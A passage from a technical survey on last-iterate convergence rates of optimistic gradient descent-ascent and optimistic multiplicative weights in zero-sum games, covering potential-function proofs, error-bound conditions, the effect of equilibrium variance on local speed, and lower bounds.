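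Golowich and colleagues instead follow a corrected vector, which in Popov's notation is G(zₜ) + Cₜ₋₁G(wₜ₋₁) for certain matrices Cₜ. In a bilinear game all the Cₜ are equal, and each step multiplies the vector's component in each direction by the root λ from the exact calculation. In other games the matrices must be computed backwards from the end of the run, so the potential at step t, which they call adaptive, depends on gradients from later steps. The proof can use these gradients because OGDA is deterministic. Starting from a step where the gradient is already of order 1/√T, they show that the potential grows by a factor of at most 1 + O(1/T) per step, and therefore by at most a constant factor over the rest of the run.

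This gave the first last-iterate rate for OGDA in general unconstrained convex–concave games:

‖G(w_T)‖ ≤ 60D/(η√T),

where D bounds the distance of the starting points from an equilibrium. The step size may be at most 1/(150L), and smaller still if the second derivatives of the payoffs change quickly. With η = 1/(150L), the bound is 9,000·LD/√T. The gradient at the start is at most LD, so the theorem tells us something new only after 81 million steps. Golowich and colleagues made no attempt to optimise the constants.

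With constraints, the length of the gradient no longer measures error. In the game with payoffs 1, 2 in the first row and 3, 4 in the second, the equilibrium is the first row against the second column. There G(z) = (2, 4, −1, −2), which has length 5 even though the error is zero. The gradient pushes each player further towards the action they already play with certainty, but the simplex constraint prevents them from moving.

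Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, therefore count only the part of the gradient that the players can still follow. Let N(z) be the set of vectors c with c·(v − z) ≤ 0 for every permitted v, that is, the directions that point straight out of the permitted set at z. The tangent residual is

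r(z) = min over c in N(z) of ‖G(z) + c‖.

In the interior of an unconstrained problem, N(z) contains only zero and r(z) is the length of the gradient. In the example above, r is zero at the equilibrium. A small residual also guarantees a small duality gap. For the minimising c and any v, c·(z − v) ≥ 0, so

G(z)·(z − v) ≤ (G(z) + c)·(z − v) ≤ r(z)‖z − v‖.

In a matrix game the gap is therefore at most 2r(z).

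More familiar measures would have been convenient, but Cai and colleagues found numerical examples in which they rise during a run of the extragradient method. These measures include the duality gap and the natural residual, which is the distance a projected gradient step of size 1 would cover. The tangent residual never rises under the extragradient method. For OGDA it needs a correction, and the potential becomes

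Φₜ = r(zₜ)² + ‖G(zₜ) − G(wₜ₋₁)‖².

Without constraints, the proof that Φ never rises takes only a few lines. Write a = G(wₜ₋₁), b = G(wₜ), h = G(zₜ) and k = G(zₜ₊₁). Expanding the squares confirms that

Φₜ − Φₜ₊₁ = ½‖a + b − 2h‖² + 2b·(h − k) + 2(¼‖b − a‖² − ‖b − k‖²).

The square is nonnegative. Since ηb = zₜ − zₜ₊₁, the middle term is a positive multiple of the inner product of the change in the gradient and the change in position. Convexity in x and concavity in y make it nonnegative, and in a bilinear game it is zero. For the last bracket, wₜ − zₜ₊₁ = η(b − a), so ‖b − k‖ is at most ηL‖b − a‖. If η ≤ 1/(2L), this is at most half of ‖b − a‖, so the last bracket is also nonnegative.

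Such an identity is harder to guess than to check, especially with constraints. Cai and colleagues used sum-of-squares programming, a computer search for a combination of known inequalities that leaves only squares. Their first certificate for the constrained extragradient method was an identity between polynomials of degree 8 in 27 variables, which they later replaced with a much shorter one. The same kind of search produced the correction term for OGDA.

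The resulting theorem holds for any closed convex set of strategies and any η < 1/(2L). If the run starts with w₀ = z₀ at distance D from an equilibrium, the choice η = 1/(2√2·L) gives approximately

r(z_T) ≤ 8.1·LD/√T.

This bound falls below LD after about 66 steps instead of 81 million. In a matrix game, the duality gap of z_T is at most 16.2·LD/√T, and the bound for the strategies actually played is about 3.3 times larger. With n and m actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, L is at most √(nm) and D is at most 2, so the rate is uniform over these games.

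Gorbunov, Gidel and Taylor worked on the same problem at the same time in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2022), using a different computer-assisted method. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues credit both papers with the best rate known to hold for every zero-sum matrix game.

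However, the uniform bound greatly overestimates the number of steps needed in easy games. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, starting from p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, it guarantees a gap of 0.01 at z_T only after about 1.3 million steps. OGDA with the same step size reaches this gap in fewer than 100 steps, according to the exact formula.

### From a falling potential to linear convergence

The linear rate needs one more fact about the game, namely that a pair far from equilibrium gives the players a strong incentive to move. Wei and colleagues state this as a condition they call saddle-point metric subregularity. For every pair z that is not an equilibrium, with z* the equilibrium nearest to it,

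max over v of G(z)·(z − v)/‖z − v‖ ≥ C‖z − z*‖,

where C > 0 may depend on the game. A condition of this type is called an error bound, because it bounds the unknown distance to the solution by something one can compute at z.

The proof uses Popov's inequality, with u chosen as the equilibrium nearest to zₜ. The potential is

Θₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ*‖² + (1/16)‖zₜ − wₜ₋₁‖²,

where zₜ* is that nearest equilibrium, and each step lowers it by at least (15/16)mₜ². By the bound on movement given earlier, mₜ is at least 0.63·ηC times the distance of zₜ₊₁ from the equilibria. The fall is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the squared distance. It also covers the second term of Θₜ₊₁, since that term is one sixteenth of a squared movement already contained in mₜ². So the potential shrinks by a fixed factor, and for η ≤ 1/(8L) the theorem reads

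dist(wₜ)² ≤ 64·dist(z₁)²·(1 + K)⁻ᵗ, with K = min(16η²C²/81, 1/2),

where dist is the distance to the nearest equilibrium. The step size depends only on L, and the players don't need to know C.

Every matrix game satisfies the condition. The duality gap of (p, q) is the largest entry of A'p minus the smallest entry of Aq, so it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one for each pair of actions. Along a straight line leading away from the nearest equilibrium, the gap therefore rises from zero with a positive slope, and because the gap is convex, this slope never decreases. Hoffman's bound, a classical result on linear inequalities, shows that the slopes along all such lines are at least some positive constant. The gap is then at least that constant times the distance to the nearest equilibrium, and dividing by ‖z − v‖ ≤ 2 gives the condition.

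The argument does not require a unique equilibrium. If there are several, the flat bottom of the graph is wider, and the distance is measured to its nearest point. The same reasoning applies to any bilinear game whose strategy sets are polytopes, meaning bounded sets with finitely many flat sides.

Curvature can prevent linear convergence. Near the bottom of a parabola, the height is far smaller than the distance from the lowest point, and the incentive to move shrinks in the same way. Wei and colleagues account for this by replacing ‖z − z*‖ in the condition with ‖z − z*‖^(1+β). For β > 0, their bound on the squared distance falls only like t^(−1/β). They also construct a bilinear game on a set with a curved boundary in which the squared distance can't shrink faster than 1/t². Payoffs can cause the same problem on the ordinary simplex. If x and y are the two players' probabilities of choosing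 their first action, the payoff x⁶ − xy − y⁶ satisfies only the weakened condition, with β = 4.

For matching pennies, the general theorem guarantees convergence about ten times slower than the exact rate. In the interior, the players can follow the whole gradient, and the left side of the condition equals twice the distance. In a corner, one player is already at the limit and only the other can move, so C = √2. With L = 2 and η = 1/16, K is about 0.0015, which guarantees a tenfold reduction in the distance about every 3,000 steps, apart from the initial factor of 64. The exact calculation gives 288 steps. The looser bound is reasonable because the theorem's proof also covers paths along the boundary.

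### How OGDA can have both rates

Now let the payoffs be 1 for a match and 1 − σ otherwise, with σ between 0 and 2. Then σ = 2 gives the usual matching pennies game, and σ = 0.002 gives the earlier game with payoffs 1 and 0.998. The equilibrium is always (1/2, 1/2). Since C = σ/√2, the guaranteed rate scales with σ² as σ shrinks, and so does the exact rate.

The next table gives the duality gap under OGDA with η = 0.1, starting from p = 0.75 and q = 0.5. It uses the exact factor for each σ. The actual gap can be up to about 1.4 times larger, depending on the players' position around the equilibrium.

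| Steps | Payoffs 1 and −1 | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 0.98 | 1 and 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.00068 | 0.00049 |

Each column eventually falls exponentially, as the linear rate requires. The largest entry in each row falls only as 1/√T, or about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in the number of steps. The gap starts out larger in games with larger σ, but OGDA also shrinks it faster, so the worst case for a given T is an intermediate value, σ = 1/(η√T), where the gap after T steps is still about 1.5/√T.

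Golowich and colleagues point out that the order of the quantifiers matters, that is, whether one fixes the game and then lets T grow or fixes T and then looks for the worst game. Cai and colleagues note that the linear bound may become the better of the two only after a number of steps exponential in the number of actions.

### Why the boundary is harder for OMWU

OMWU has a potential of the same kind, with KL divergences in place of squared distances. For payoffs between −1 and 1, η ≤ 1/8 and any equilibrium z*, Wei and colleagues show that

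KL(z*, zₜ) + (1/16)KL(zₜ, wₜ₋₁)

falls at each step by at least 15/16 of the movement, here KL(zₜ₊₁, wₜ) + KL(wₜ, zₜ). As before, the question is whether OMWU moves enough when it is far from equilibrium.

OMWU can be extremely slow near the boundary. Suppose that in matching pennies both players show heads with probability 0.999999. The first player loses almost every round, and the duality gap is almost 2. A gradient step with η = 0.1 lowers the first player's probability of heads by 0.1. A multiplicative step with the same η lowers it by about 0.0000002, because it can only multiply the one-in-a-million chance of tails by a factor near 1.2. Unlike OGDA, OMWU also never leaves any pair of pure actions, whatever the payoffs, since multiplying a zero probability leaves it at zero.

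The last step of Popov's proof fails for the same reason. He takes a point that the iterates approach repeatedly and passes to the limit in the update rule. The corresponding rule for OMWU contains the logarithms of the probabilities, which go to minus infinity at the boundary. Orabona points out that Semenov overlooked this in a 2017 extension of Popov's proof, which is valid only for distance measures that are differentiable on the whole permitted set.

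Daskalakis and Panageas prove convergence for matrix games with a unique equilibrium in two stages. They first show that the iterates come close to the equilibrium, then use the eigenvalues of the linearised update to show that each further step brings them closer. Their proof requires an exponentially small step size, far smaller than anyone would use. It gives no explicit rate, although Wei and colleagues read the argument as suggesting a rate of 1/T^(1/9).

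Wei and colleagues keep the uniqueness assumption but allow any fixed step size up to 1/8, and they prove a linear rate. Their key observation is that the falling potential itself keeps the players away from the dangerous part of the boundary. If both start from uniform probabilities over M and N actions, a short calculation shows that an action with equilibrium probability z*(i) > 0 never falls below exp(−log(MN)/z*(i)). Let ε be the smallest of these floors. Two more constants describe the game:

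- C measures how much a player could gain, relative to the distance from equilibrium, by switching among the actions that the equilibrium uses.
- ξ is the smallest loss from an action that the equilibrium does not use, played against the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

Far from the equilibrium, the movement is at least η²ε⁴C²/64 times the square of the KL divergence. The factor ε⁴ comes from squaring the losses in two conversions. OMWU's rule controls relative changes in the probabilities, and for an action of probability ε the absolute change may be smaller by a factor ε. Bounding KL by the ordinary distance introduces another factor 1/ε. When the potential falls in proportion to its square, the rate is only 1/t, but this is enough to bring the players close to the equilibrium. There, each step multiplies the probability of every action the equilibrium doesn't use by at most 1 − ηξ/2.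 The movement is then at least η²ε³C²ξ²/128 times the KL divergence, and convergence becomes linear.

These constants can be extremely small. With ten actions per player and a smallest equilibrium probability of 0.05, the floor ε is 10⁻⁴⁰, so the theorem does not guarantee that the linear phase has started until after more than 10¹⁶⁰ steps. The theorem for OGDA has no such floor and no slow first phase. Chen and colleagues' bound for OMWU with an interior equilibrium is much sharper, because its exponent contains the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability instead of an exponential of its reciprocal.

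The proof needs a unique equilibrium because C is defined by comparing every pair with one particular equilibrium. At a second equilibrium, the distance from the first is positive but neither player has anything to gain, so C is zero. Wei and colleagues suspected that the uniqueness assumption was unnecessary, since OMWU still converged linearly when they tried it on a five-action game with a range of equilibria.

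Orabona's proof does not need the assumption and covers any fixed η < 1/(3L) and any start with all probabilities positive. For payoffs between −1 and 1, L is at most 1 in the norms that suit OMWU, so any η below 1/3 works. The potential again decreases, so the steps between iterates shrink to zero. Because the simplex is bounded, some subsequence of the iterates converges to a point z̄. Each player's actions with positive probability at z̄ must all earn the same payoff there, or their probabilities would keep changing. It remains to show that no action with probability zero at z̄ would earn more.

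Suppose there is such an action, and call its current probability r. Near z̄, each step multiplies r by at least some fixed ρ > 1, so the step's KL movement is at least a constant times r. The movements have a finite sum, so the values of r over all visits near z̄ do too. Now measure the KL divergence from z̄ instead of from an equilibrium. This divergence can rise because z̄ may not be an equilibrium, but near z̄ each step raises it by at most a constant times r, plus a term from the previous movement. On a late enough visit, the remaining rises are too small to let the players leave, so they stay near z̄ forever. Then r grows by at least the factor ρ at every step, which is impossible because r must stay near zero. So z̄ is an equilibrium, and because the potential measured from z̄ falls, the whole sequence converges to it.

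ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found this boundary argument, and Orabona documents the prompts and the failed attempts. Orabona's theorem guarantees that OMWU converges in games with several equilibria, but it gives no rate, because the proof by contradiction does not bound how long a better action's probability can stay near zero before it recovers. OGDA has a proven linear rate in these games.

### A linear rate that depends only on the size of the game

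Fasoulakis and colleagues stated in August 2026 that it was still open whether the last iterate can converge linearly (geometrically) in every zero-sum matrix game at a rate that depends only on the number of actions. OGDA with a fixed step size cannot do this, because its worst gap over the two-action games in the table is of order 1/√T after T steps, so the question is about other learning rules.

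Their own method is a variant of multiplicative weights in which each player first makes a very large trial step, close to a best response, and then takes a small actual step against the opponent's trial. In the limit where the trial is an exact best response, and for payoffs between 0 and 1, they show that

KL after the step ≤ KL before − η·(duality gap) + 4η².

The KL divergence falls in proportion to the gap, however close the strategies are to the boundary. If both players start by playing ten actions uniformly and η = 0.01, the divergence is at most 4.6 at the start and drops by at least 0.0001 at each step where the gap exceeds 0.05. The gap must therefore reach 0.05 within about 46,000 steps, whatever the payoffs. Fasoulakis and colleagues also prove that play converges to the exact solution at a geometric rate when the equilibrium is unique, but this rate depends on the eigenvalues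 of the update at the equilibrium, which vary from game to game.

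## The variance of the equilibrium strategy and the speed near the solution

Near an interior equilibrium, the eigenvalue calculation for OGDA also gives OMWU's speed, once the payoff matrix is multiplied by the covariance matrices of the two equilibrium strategies. No published theorem appears to state a convergence rate in terms of "the variance of the Nash equilibrium". The nearest result is from Hadiji and Sachs, who use the same covariance matrices to find which step sizes make an equilibrium stable, but give no rate. The rate below comes from a short derivation using OMWU's update rule and the root formula for OGDA.

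### OMWU near an equilibrium is OGDA in other units

Let (p*, q*) be an interior equilibrium, and write p = p* + a and q = q* + b, where the entries of a and of b are small and sum to zero. All of the first player's actions earn the same payoff against q*, so Aq* multiplies every probability by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels it. To first order, the update becomes

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ − ηΣ_p A(2bₜ − bₜ₋₁),

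bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + ηΣ_q A'(2aₜ − aₜ₋₁),

where Σ_p = diag(p*) − p*p*' and Σ_q is the same expression in q*. These matrices are the equilibrium variances. The diagonal entries of Σ_p are p*(i)(1 − p*(i)), the variance of the event that a random draw from p* gives action i. The other entries are negative, because drawing one action rules out the rest.

A change of units turns this into a familiar recursion. Put a = Σ_p^(1/2)α and b = Σ_q^(1/2)β. Then α and β follow unconstrained OGDA exactly, with A replaced by

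B = Σ_p^(1/2) A Σ_q^(1/2).

We call the nonzero singular values of B the frequencies ω. Their squares are the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ_p A Σ_q A'. The root formula for OGDA applies with s = ηω. For small steps, play turns around the equilibrium by about ηω radians per step, which is why we call ω a frequency. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a fraction of about η²ω²/2 per step.

The payoff variance is Var_p(Aq) + Var_q(A'p), where Var_p(Aq) is the variance of the first player's payoff when an action is drawn from p against a fixed q, and Var_q(A'p) is the same for the second player. In the new units, near the equilibrium, |α|² + |β|² is twice the KL divergence and |Bβ|² + |B'α|² is the payoff variance, so the KL divergence falls by about η²/2 times the payoff variance per step. This is consistent with a result of Lazarsfeld and colleagues, who prove that when the step size is small,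 each OMWU step lowers the KL divergence by between η²/20 and 5η²/4 times the payoff variance.

### Two actions each

With two actions per player there is only one frequency, and

ω² = D² p*(1 − p*) q*(1 − q*), where D = a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂.

D measures how much the effect of switching rows depends on the column. The other factors are the variances of the two equilibrium strategies.

Compare two games with D = 2. One is matching pennies for half a unit, with equilibrium probabilities (0.5, 0.5) for both players. The other is

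A = [ −0.7, −0.9 ; −0.9, 0.9 ],

where both players use their first action 90 percent of the time at equilibrium. With η = 0.2, the root formula gives:

| | Equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) | Equilibrium at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each strategy | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Frequency ω under OMWU | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| OMWU steps per turn | 62 | 174 |
| OMWU steps per tenfold reduction in distance | about 450 | about 3,550 |
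| OGDA steps per tenfold reduction in distance | about 108 | about 108 |

Lazarsfeld and colleagues plot 1,500 iterations of OMWU on two games with these equilibria and this step size. Convergence is much slower in the game with the equilibrium at (0.9, 0.1). If D = 2 and play is already close to equilibrium, 1,500 steps shrink the distance by a factor of about 2,000 in the balanced game and less than 3 in the other.

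At an interior equilibrium of a two-action game, ω² also equals the variance of the payment made in each round. In the balanced game the payment is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. In the other game it is −0.7 in 81 percent of rounds, −0.9 in 18 percent and 0.9 in 1 percent, which gives a variance of 0.0324, or 0.18². This variance differs from the payoff variance defined earlier, which is zero at an interior equilibrium.

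If the payoffs must stay between −1 and 1, larger stakes cannot make up for a lopsided equilibrium. D can reach 4 when the equilibrium is at (0.5, 0.5), but only about 2.2 when both players use one action 90 percent of the time. Let δ be the probability of the rarer action. When δ is small for both players, ω² is at most about 4δ², and the number of steps grows like 1/δ². With D = 2, η = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, a tenfold reduction takes about 294,000 steps. If only one player has a rare action and the other plays both actions equally often, ω² is proportional to δ, and the same reduction takes about 11,600 steps.

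### Why OGDA's speed does not depend on the variance

In the interior, an OGDA step changes p by −η times the predicted payoffs, after subtracting their average, and does not otherwise depend on the current p. With two actions each, this replaces p*(1 − p*) and q*(1 − q*) with 1/2, so ω² = D²/4 wherever the equilibrium lies. The formula holds only while the path stays off the boundary. Around an equilibrium at (0.9, 0.1), both players must therefore stay within 0.1 of their equilibrium probabilities.

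OMWU instead adds the payoffs to the logarithms of the probabilities. If an action has probability p and its log-odds rise by a small amount u, its probability rises by p(1 − p)u. So when the second player drifts from q*, the first player's response is proportional to p*(1 − p*), and the second player's reaction to that response is proportional to q*(1 − q*). Each cycle around the equilibrium involves both responses, so ω² contains both variances.

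Other methods have their own version of this factor. Optimistic methods of this type use a penalty function R, applied to each probability, which determines how far a given payoff difference moves the strategy. With two actions, the factor that takes the place of p*(1 − p*) is

1 / ( R″(p*) + R″(1 − p*) ).

For R(p) = p²/2, this quantity is 1/2, as in OGDA. For the negative entropy, R(p) = p log p, it is the variance of the equilibrium strategy, p*(1 − p*), as in OMWU. For the log-barrier, R(p) = −log p, it is close to the square of the rarer action's probability when that probability is small. With η = 0.2, the log-barrier method needs about 1,840 steps per tenfold reduction in the balanced game and about 295,000 in the lopsided one. The variance therefore sets the speed for the entropy penalty specifically.

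All of these methods still converge linearly when an interior equilibrium exists. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves this for negative entropy, the log-barrier and the Tsallis entropies, a family of penalties between those two. The paper's harmonic games are many-player games that satisfy a balance condition, and they include every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium.

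Regret matching, the update rule behind the strongest poker programs, plays each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret, so a small probability does not slow an action's growth as it does in OMWU. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) study a version whose step size is the inverse of the length of the regret vector. They show that this length converges to a finite limit, so the step size converges too. Near a unique equilibrium, the speed then depends on the limiting step size and the singular values of the payoff matrix, restricted to the actions in use and with the value of the game subtracted, but not on a covariance matrix. The relevant singular value is 1 in the balanced game above and 1.64 in the lopsided one, so the payoff matrix alone should not make the lopsided game slower, although the limiting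 step sizes may differ. In Li and Huang's runs on random games, the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000.

### One rare action among several

With three or more actions, a player's strategy has a covariance matrix, and OMWU can be extremely slow even when the trace of that matrix is large. The trace is the sum of the variances of the individual actions, and it equals the chance that two independent draws from the strategy differ.

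Take matching pennies with a third action for each player:

A = [ 1, −1, −ε ; −1, 1, −ε ; −ε, −ε, 1 − 2ε ].

At equilibrium, both players choose the third action with probability ε and divide the rest equally between heads and tails. There are two frequencies. Play circles between heads and tails with frequency 1 − ε, and between the third action and the other two with frequency ε(1 − ε). With η = 0.2, the numbers of steps per tenfold reduction are:

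| ε | Trace for each player | OMWU, heads against tails | OMWU, third action against the rest | OGDA, slowest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 252 | 2,320 | 252 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 135 | 14,200 | 252 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 110 | 1,170,000 | 252 |

Even in the last row, the trace is higher than the fair coin's 0.5. Almost all of the trace comes from the choice between heads and tails, which has an eigenvalue of 0.495 in the covariance matrix. The rare action has an eigenvalue of only 0.015, but it determines when the whole strategy gets close to equilibrium.

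The variance of the payment is misleading in the same way. With any number of actions, it equals the sum of all the squared frequencies, so it gives an upper bound on the smallest one but no lower bound. For ε = 0.01, the variance is 0.98, while the smaller squared frequency is about 0.0001. The speed near the solution depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ_p A Σ_q A', which involves both players' covariance matrices and how the payoffs link them.

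No eigenvalue of a mixed strategy's covariance matrix exceeds 1/2. If the equilibrium is interior and unique, the smallest frequency under OMWU is therefore at most half the smallest singular value that governs OGDA. At the same small step size, OMWU then needs at least about four times as many steps as OGDA per tenfold reduction. Matching pennies is close to this minimum, since OMWU takes about 450 steps and OGDA takes 108.

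### Actions that the equilibrium does not use

OMWU can approach a pure equilibrium quickly even though such an equilibrium has zero variance. Hadiji and Sachs show that each action outside the equilibrium contributes an eigenvalue exp(−η × loss), where the loss is what the player gives up by playing that action against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The covariance matrices cover only the actions the equilibrium uses.

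In the earlier game with payoffs 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, the equilibrium is the first row against the second column. The first player loses 2 units by choosing the wrong row, and the second player loses 1 by choosing the wrong column. With η = 0.2, the probability of the wrong row falls tenfold about every 6 steps, and that of the wrong column about every 12. Neither player mixes at equilibrium, so there are no frequencies.

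OMWU removes an inferior action at a rate proportional to η, but it converges to the correct proportions of a mixed strategy at a rate proportional to η². A small step size therefore slows convergence much more when the equilibrium is mixed. The difficult cases are equilibria that use an action rarely, and those where an unused action would do almost as well as the ones in use.

### With several equilibria, the starting point selects the variance

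If a game has several interior equilibria, their variances may differ, and so may the speed of OMWU. The speed depends on the variance of the equilibrium that play approaches.

Suppose that in matching pennies the first player may also abstain, in which case nobody pays:

A = [ 1, −1 ; −1, 1 ; 0, 0 ].

The second player's equilibrium strategy is still (1/2, 1/2). The first player may abstain with any probability, as long as heads and tails are equally likely. If each has probability x, then ω² = 2x. Abstaining more often lowers the variance of the payment and slows OMWU down.

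A conserved quantity determines the limit. Any two of the first player's equilibrium strategies differ by a multiple of (1, 1, −2), and the sum of each column of A weighted by (1, 1, −2) is zero. OMWU's updates to the log probabilities therefore cancel in log p(heads) + log p(tails) − 2 log p(abstain), so this quantity keeps its starting value.

In two runs of the same game, η = 0.2 and the second player starts at 0.6 heads. If the first player starts by choosing all three options with equal probability, the limit also has x = 1/3, and the final approach takes about 166 steps per tenfold reduction. If the first player starts with 98 percent abstention and 1 percent each for heads and tails, the limit has x = 0.01, and the final approach takes about 5,750 steps per tenfold reduction. OGDA takes about 21 steps for the same reduction in both cases once it is close enough to stay off the boundary.

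Chen and colleagues prove the general version for preference games, in which both players choose from the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Among all equilibria, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the current strategy is the same at every step, so it is the only possible limit. From a uniform start, this is the equilibrium with the highest entropy. A high-entropy equilibrium tends not to include actions that are played very rarely, so a uniform start is a sensible default for fast convergence.

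The harmonic-games paper by Lazarsfeld and colleagues extends this to other penalty functions and proves that the iterates converge to the selected equilibrium at a linear rate. This supplies the rate missing from Orabona's theorem, which covers games with several equilibria, as long as one of them is interior. The constant in the rate depends on the starting point as well as the game, as it must in the abstention example. The harmonic-games theorem requires a step size of at most 1/880, and often much less, so it doesn't cover the step sizes used in these calculations.

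### A small variance allows longer steps

All the comparisons so far hold η fixed, which somewhat disadvantages OMWU. Only the product ηω matters near an equilibrium, so a small ω allows a larger η.

Hadiji and Sachs give the exact limit, and they let the players use different step sizes η_x and η_y. For a zero-sum game with a unique interior equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby play if

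η_x η_y ω_max² < 1/3,

and it is unstable if the left side is greater than 1/3. Here ω_max is the largest frequency. With two actions each, the threshold for the product of the step sizes is

1 / ( 3D² p*(1 − p*) q*(1 − q*) ).

The threshold is about 1.33 for the balanced game in the worked example and about 10.3 for the lopsided one. With equal step sizes, η can be as large as 1.15 in the balanced game and 3.2 in the lopsided one. If one could start close to the lopsided game's equilibrium, η = 2.8 would reduce the distance to it tenfold in about 8 steps.

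Players who don't know the equilibrium must first get close to it. Hadiji and Sachs also prove convergence from any start with all probabilities positive, provided that η_x η_y a_max² ≤ 1/6 and the update has finitely many fixed points, where a_max is the largest absolute payoff. Their potential divides each player's KL movement by that player's step size, so the condition again involves the step sizes only through their product. This condition allows η up to 0.82 in the balanced game, where the local limit is 1.15. In the lopsided game it allows only 0.45, about a seventh of the local limit, because it depends on the largest payoff and not on the variance. At η = 0.45, a tenfold reduction near the lopsided equilibrium takes about 700 steps instead of 3,550. It is not known whether such a game also converges from every start with much longer steps, although the simulations of Hadiji and Sachs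 suggest that the global condition is stricter than necessary.

Longer steps help much less when there are several frequencies. In the three-action game, ω_max/ω_min is exactly 1/ε, and ω_max limits the step size. With η = 1/(2ω_max), the error in the slowest direction still takes about 1,840 steps to shrink tenfold for ε = 0.1 and about 184,000 for ε = 0.01. For OGDA, ω_max/ω_min is 3 for every ε.

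Another part of their analysis varies the optimistic correction itself. Let each player add m times the latest change in the payoffs, so that m = 1 is OMWU and m = 0 is plain multiplicative weights. The threshold 1/3 becomes

(2m − 1) / ( m²(2m + 1) ).

For m ≤ 1/2, the equilibrium is unstable at every step size. This matches the small-step calculation, in which the plain update raises the squared distance by a fraction s² per step and the correction lowers it by 2ms². The stability threshold peaks at about 0.36 when m is about 0.81, so weakening the correction from m = 1 to this value allows slightly longer steps. But at the same small step size, the squared distance then shrinks by a fraction of only 0.62s² per step instead of s².

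### From local speed to guarantees for a whole run

Near the equilibrium, the number of steps grows as a power of 1/δ, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability. The proven bounds for a whole run can be exponential in 1/δ because they also include the time that play might spend close to the boundary before it gets near the equilibrium.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues' work on slow OMWU shows both kinds of dependence in one theorem. For a game with a unique interior equilibrium and small steps, they prove that

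KLₜ₊₁ ≤ KLₜ · (1 − η²σ²wₜ²/20),

where σ is the smallest singular value of the game, restricted to changes that sum to zero, and wₜ is the smallest probability in the current strategies. Near the equilibrium wₜ is close to δ, so the guaranteed speed is proportional to δ². That is the right power for two-action games in which both players have a rare action. In the lopsided game, the guarantee near equilibrium is about 65 times slower than the exact rate.

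To cover the whole run, the theorem has to replace wₜ² with a lower bound that holds at every step. This bound is exp(−2Λ/δ), where Λ is the cross-entropy between the equilibrium and the start, which equals 2 log 2 for uniform starts with two actions each. In the lopsided game, the bound is about 10⁻¹², whereas δ² is 0.01. The guarantee for the whole run is another 10 billion times slower because it assumes that play is at the worst point it could visit at every step.

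Chen and colleagues avoid this for preference games with an interior equilibrium by asking how long play can remain near the boundary. Suppose most of the probability is on a few options that are nearly balanced against each other, while a neglected option would do better against them. OMWU then multiplies the neglected option's probability by a steady factor at each step, so its recovery time is proportional to the logarithm of its inverse probability, not to the inverse probability itself. If the option has an advantage of 0.1 and η = 0.2, its probability grows by about 2 percent per step and takes about 2,100 steps to rise from 10⁻²⁰ to 0.01. The earlier proof by Wei and colleagues measures progress by how much the probabilities move, which is almost zero for most of that time.

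To make this growth count, Chen and colleagues add a second term to the potential, which keeps falling while the neglected option recovers. The resulting bound on the initial phase is a polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is again the smallest equilibrium probability. For typical step sizes it is of order

KL₁³ (ηL)² n² / (C⁴ε⁶),

where KL₁ is the divergence at the start, L the largest margin, n the number of options and C the response constant from their linear rate. With ten options, a uniform start, ε = 0.05, C = 0.1 and ηL = 0.1, KL₁ is at most about 0.63 and the expression at most about 1.6 × 10¹¹ steps, up to a constant factor. Wei and colleagues' bound, as Chen and colleagues restate it for this setting, exceeds 10⁸⁰. A bound of order 10¹¹ steps is still useless as a practical forecast, and Chen and colleagues say that neither phase of their analysis is tight.

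The local formula shows how loose the second phase can be. Take three options with cyclic preferences and equilibrium probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The margin between any two of them must be proportional to the equilibrium probability of the third. If k is the factor of proportionality, both frequencies satisfy

ω² = k² p₁p₂p₃.

If two options each have a small probability ε, then ω² is about k²ε², where the largest margin determines k. Chen and colleagues' exponent contains ε³C², and C is bounded away from zero in this example, so their guaranteed rate is too slow by a factor of order 1/ε. If only one option is rare, ω² is proportional to ε and the guaranteed rate is too slow by a factor of order 1/ε².

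Their theorem does not cover games in which the two players have different roles, such as the lopsided two-action game. For two-action games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponential form as their upper bound, but it holds only up to a number of steps T that one fixes before choosing the game. This bound does not contradict the polynomial speed near the equilibrium, because play in such a game may still be far from reaching that region after T steps.

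## Lower bounds and what they leave possible

Several of the methods above converge far faster in actual runs than their guarantees show, so a slow guarantee is weak evidence that a method is slow. A lower bound is stronger evidence because it identifies a game on which the error stays large. Its meaning depends on which methods it covers, how error is measured, and whether the hard game may change with the number of steps T. The hard games in this section all change with T, so the bounds rule out uniform rates without contradicting linear convergence in each fixed game.

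### Weak payoffs and the 1/√T barrier

By the exact formula, an OGDA step in a direction with singular value σ multiplies the distance to the solution by about 1 − η²σ²/2 when ησ is small. The duality gap is proportional to σ times the distance, so from a starting distance of 1 the gap after T steps is about

σ · exp(−η²σ²T/2).

Because x and y are unconstrained, the gap over all deviations would be infinite, so it is taken only over deviations within a fixed distance of the solution, here 1.

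As in the earlier table for matching pennies, the worst case is the intermediate value σ = 1/(η√T). The gap there is about 0.61/(η√T).

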